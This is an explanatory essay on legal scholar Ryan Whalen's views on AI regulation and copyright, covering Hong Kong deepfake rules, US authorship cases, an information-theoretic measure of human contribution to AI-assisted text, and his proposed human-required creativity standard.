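Whalen gave his clearest public view on AI regulation in an interview with Liu and Yau for the *South China Morning Post* article *Who needs a teacher?*, probably in March 2023. He said it was too early for a comprehensive law on generative AI because nobody yet knew the full range of its uses. He did think governments might want narrow rules for problems that had already appeared, such as pornography with another person's face swapped in. This is compatible with his call for forethought about generic technologies, which he addressed mainly to their developers.

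On a radio programme that month, he also discussed whether to regulate ChatGPT, according to HKU Law and Technology Centre's *Ryan Whalen on ChatGPT* (2023). In June he gave a public lecture, announced in HKU Law and Technology Centre's *Generative AI & the Law* (2023), on whether to expect fully automated robot lawyers or human lawyers who rely more on technology. Outside copyright, he does not seem to have published any opinion article or consultation response on AI regulation or AI risk. He made his 2023 remarks a few months after ChatGPT's release and may have changed his mind since.

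The problem he mentioned later came up at his own university, where a student was accused of using AI to make pornographic images of classmates and other women. South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong should ban deepfake porn to protect victims* reported calls for a ban after the accusations. *香港律政司研立法規管人工智能* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, reported in June that the justice secretary, Paul Lam, was considering legislation against harmful uses such as deepfake fraud, with guidelines or public education for some other areas. By December a government working group had completed a first review of more than 600 existing laws, according to *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The government was still deciding whether to amend them or pass new ones. Lam's approach is close to the narrow rules that Whalen favoured in 2023, though there is no sign that Whalen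 influenced it.

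## An experiment and a legal argument on generative AI and copyright

US copyright law protects a work only if it has a human author and at least a "modicum of creativity". Most works easily meet the second requirement, including ordinary photographs, poems and advertisements, though the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers did not. Generative AI has made both requirements harder to apply. A novelist who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished chapter is still its author, while someone who types "write a poem about autumn" has contributed very little to the poem. Many people now work between these two extremes, and the law has no settled way to decide how much of the result is theirs.

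Whalen worked with nine other researchers on a measure of how much of an AI-assisted text comes from the person. In an article of his own, he asks which works deserve copyright.

### US law in late 2026

The clearest ruling came in March 2025, when a federal appeals court upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register an image called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register it and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. According to Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*, the court read the Copyright Act as requiring a human author "in the first instance".

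On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but sets no precedent. People on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law on substantially AI-generated works, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026).

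The main guidance on works with some human input is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report that followed more than 10,000 public comments. According to the legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk, the report concludes that copyright requires a person to have enough control over the expressive parts of a work, which the Office judges case by case. It also concludes that prompts alone do not give a person enough control with current technology.

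Jason Allen is challenging that last point in court. He used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports his claim that he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, choosing among hundreds of images and editing the results. McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* reports over 600 prompts. The Office replied in January 2026 that the raw image is not copyrightable and called Allen's later changes in Photoshop modest. McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September, but the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

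### A measure of human contribution

The study that Whalen took part in is *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024). The team posted it as a preprint in 2024 and published it in July 2026. Three of the ten authors work at Microsoft Research Asia. (Whalen's own Microsoft fellowship had a different announced subject, copyright in users' data.)

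Their measure uses information theory, in which an event carries more information the less likely it is. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would produce that exact text. If y is the text, its self-information is

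I(y) = −log p(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A text with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one more bit.

The researchers then calculate the same quantity when the model has the person's input, x, in front of it. They call this the conditional self-information:

I(y|x) = −log p(y|x)

If the prompt contains most of what ends up in the text, the text is no longer surprising and this second number is small. The human contribution is the share of the surprise that the prompt removes:

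human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Suppose a short verse has 200 bits of information when the model has no prompt. If a person supplies a full draft, the figure might fall to 50 bits, making the human contribution (200 − 50) / 200, or 0.75. If the person supplies only a title, the figure might fall to 180 bits, making the contribution 0.10.

Often nobody knows what the user typed, and the text alone isn't enough to determine how much they contributed. They could have pasted in the finished text and asked the model to repeat it, which would make the human contribution nearly 100%. Xie and colleagues therefore estimate the smallest share that a person must have supplied for the model to have plausibly written the text.

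They do this by setting a ceiling, c, on how surprising each token can be, on average, when a model writes from a suitable prompt. For a text of N tokens,

minimum human contribution = (I(y) − N × c) / I(y)

To find the ceiling, the researchers had each model answer each of 2,500 prompts from real users five times. They added one standard deviation to the average surprise per token, which gave about 0.55 for Llama-3. A text of 100 tokens would then have a ceiling of 55. If its self-information is 220, the minimum contribution is (220 − 55) / 220, or 0.75. If its self-information is only 50, the result is slightly below zero, which the researchers interpret to mean that a model could have produced the text with almost no human help.

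### Tests of the measure

To test the measure, the team needed texts with a known amount of human input. They collected 2,000 examples of each of four kinds of writing and reduced each example to a summary, a title and a subject, using GPT-3.5 to write any that were missing. They then asked AI models either to polish the original or to write a new text from one of these shorter versions.

| Kind of text | Average words in original | In summary | In title | In subject |
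|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 533 | 78 | 9 | 4 |
| Poems | 208 | 48 | 4 | Not used |
| Patent abstracts | 172 | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| Paper abstracts | 134 | 68 | 10 | 3 |

Scores followed the expected order, from highest for polishing to lowest for writing from only a subject. They also differed between kinds of text, which makes sense because a summary has about half as many words as a paper abstract and about a seventh as many as a news article.

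The researchers generated texts with six models: Llama-3, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies often keep their models' probabilities private, so the team also used one model to score text written by another. The scores stayed in the same order, which matters because a court or university may not know which model somebody used.

To compare the measure with human judgment, three annotators looked at 1,500 pairs of inputs and outputs and chose the one with the higher human contribution. Their majority choice agreed with the measure in 95.93% of pairs, and with the version that uses the text alone in 92.87%.

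These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the close cases that copyright disputes are likely to involve. Most of the disagreements were in pairs with a difference below 0.2. The instructions also told the annotators to define human contribution as the input's share of the information in the output, which is the definition behind the formula. Their agreement with the formula shows that it calculates this share fairly well, but not that people would regard the share as a measure of authorship.

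The text-only version also separated human writing from AI writing well. On four existing collections, a randomly chosen human text scored higher than a randomly chosen AI text 96% to 99% of the time. In another test, the team had Llama-3 revise news articles over several rounds. The estimated human contribution usually fell when the model added details of its own, but hardly changed when it corrected grammar.

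People with something to gain would try to raise their scores. Xie and colleagues tested two simple ways to do this, telling the model to choose words it rarely uses or to imitate human writing, and neither had much effect. Unusual words make a text more surprising both with and without the prompt, so the ratio changes little. The text-only version lacks this protection because its ceiling stays the same no matter how unusual the words are. It should therefore give a high score to a text full of rare words or misspellings, and a low score to a plain business letter written by a person.

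A user could also get one chatbot to write a draft, then paste it into a second chatbot as their own work. The formula treats all text in the prompt as human-written, so the score would be high. The researchers suggest that authors should document their input, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may succeed.

All six models are now old. The formula works with any model that gives probabilities, but the scores and the ceiling depend on the model, so the published figures may not apply to current ones. If newer models predict human writing better, the minimum contribution for the same text would fall.

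### Information and creativity

Text can contain a lot of information without being creative. The telephone list that failed to qualify for copyright in 1991 was full of names and numbers that no model could predict, so someone who pasted it into a chatbot for tidying would get a high score. Choosing one picture out of 512, by contrast, supplies at most 9 bits of information, however much taste goes into the choice. Allen's case rests partly on choices of this kind, but the measure would not apply to it because it covers only text.

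The score also depends on factors unrelated to the person. The team found that the same title scored lower when the model wrote a longer text, and that scores fell when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. A measure of shares should behave this way, but changing a setting does not make an author's idea less creative.

Xie and colleagues write that informational contribution "should not be directly equated with creativity or originality". They advise caution in copyright cases because selecting, editing and arranging AI output may also be creative, and they say they do not mean to settle who is eligible for copyright. Their measure of informational contribution could still be useful as one piece of evidence, for example to support an author who says that a chatbot only polished a finished draft.

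### The human-required creativity standard

Whalen addressed eligibility himself in *Human-Required Originality* (2026), an article for the *American Intellectual Property Law Association Quarterly Journal*. He starts from the usual American justification for copyright, that authors need a reward for work that others can easily copy. As with patents, the exclusive rights are worthwhile only if they lead to works that would not otherwise exist.

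Generative AI weakens this justification because it can produce many kinds of good-quality work at almost no cost. Suppose a copywriter and a chatbot write equally good routine descriptions of the same kettle. Current law protects only the copywriter's. Whalen finds this incoherent because the public did not need to offer copyright to get either description.

He also sees a risk to the future supply of human work. If AI replaces people in markets for routine content, fewer people may create anything, and later models would then lack the new human material they need for culture to keep developing.

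Whalen proposes to solve this by reinterpreting originality. Under his human-required creativity standard, copyright would cover only works that the best models of the time could not have generated with minimal human input. Whether a person or a machine had produced the work would not matter. The kettle description would lose its protection even if the copywriter had never used AI, while a work that needed a substantial creative contribution from a person would keep it.

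Copyright would still arise automatically, and courts would presume that a work was eligible. Someone accused of copying could then raise the defence of trivial generability by showing that a model could easily have produced the work. Whalen argues that this makes the standard workable and keeps it within international treaties, which restrict formalities such as compulsory registration. He also thinks the standard fits existing law on derivative works, such as translations and adaptations, where copyright covers only what the new author added.

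### Difficulties with the standard

Which works would qualify for copyright depends on what it means for a model to have been able to generate them. If the model must produce the same words, nearly every text longer than a few sentences would qualify, since the chance of an exact match is tiny. If it only has to produce something equally good of the same kind, much competent human work would not qualify. Whalen's incentive argument supports the second reading, because the public cares about getting a good description of the kettle, not about its exact wording. But "equally good" is a matter of judgment, and courts have traditionally avoided judging artistic merit.

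The human contribution measure, which Whalen's abstract does not mention, would be an imperfect solution. Its text-only version estimates how much a model would have needed from a person, but it scores the exact wording of a text. A dull description in slightly odd English could therefore get a high score even though a chatbot could easily write an equally useful one.

The test would also become harder to pass as models improve. Whalen would judge each work against the models available when its author made or registered it, so a novel from 2026 would not lose its copyright because a model in 2035 could write something similar. This would not protect new authors. If models learn to write good novels from a one-line request, most new novels might fail the test. On Whalen's reasoning this would be the right result, since readers would have plenty of novels even without copyright. People who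 value a book because a particular person wrote it, or who want novelists to be able to earn a living, are unlikely to agree.

Whalen hopes the standard will direct protection towards work that only people can do, but it could speed up the loss of human work that he fears. Many illustrators and writers live on routine commissions while they develop their skills, and without copyright in those commissions some may give up early. However, copyright already gives them little protection against AI, because it stops a client from copying an illustration but not from generating a different one. Whether the standard would help or harm human creators therefore depends on how much of their income comes from preventing copying, and Whalen's abstract gives no evidence on that.

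Proving trivial generability would be difficult too. A defendant would need access to a model from the right date, which its developer may have withdrawn. A newer model might reproduce the work only because it was trained on it. The defendant would also have seen the work before writing the prompt, so hindsight would be a problem, as it is when courts decide whether an invention was obvious. The presumption helps authors because it puts these difficulties on the defendant. It would help an author such as a freelance photographer less against a large company, which can pay for experts when the photographer may not be able to.

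### Rival proposals

Gershon Sng (2025), in *Stay Original*, agrees with Whalen that originality is the right doctrine to focus on, but does not think the law needs a new test for it. Sng objects to the Copyright Office's rule that applicants must disclose and disclaim AI-generated material, because it ignores how long people have used automation in creative work. Sng would have the Office apply the existing originality doctrine instead. Under this approach, a photographer would keep the copyright in an ordinary but original picture even if an image generator could make a similar one. This avoids the problem of the rising bar, but leaves in place the mismatch that Whalen complains about, in which the law rewards people for work that a machine would do for free.

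Danny Friedmann, in *Sweat and Subjectivity Copyright Impulses*, would base copyright eligibility on whether a person demonstrably had freedom of choice and used it in an original way. Friedmann rejects both the quantity of input and the quality of output as tests. This is an argument against using the human contribution measure to decide eligibility, and probably against Whalen's standard too, which is applied to the finished work rather than to how it was made. Friedmann has also proposed separate standards for human-created and AI-assisted works, with a database of AI output that the Copyright Office could compare with applications. People who work without AI would not have to compete with it for copyright, but officials would have to find out who had used it, which Whalen's test does not require.

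Blaszczyk argues that for over a century copyright has favoured powerful corporations over human creators. According to The Illusion of More's critical reply, *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*, Blaszczyk also denies that copyright gives individual creators an incentive. The reply accepts that US law could do more for authors, for example by requiring attribution, but maintains that such tensions do not make its core principles an illusion. Whalen assumes that copyright still encourages the works that AI cannot make. If Blaszczyk is right about incentives, the case for protecting those works would be weak as well, and Whalen's standard would not go far enough.
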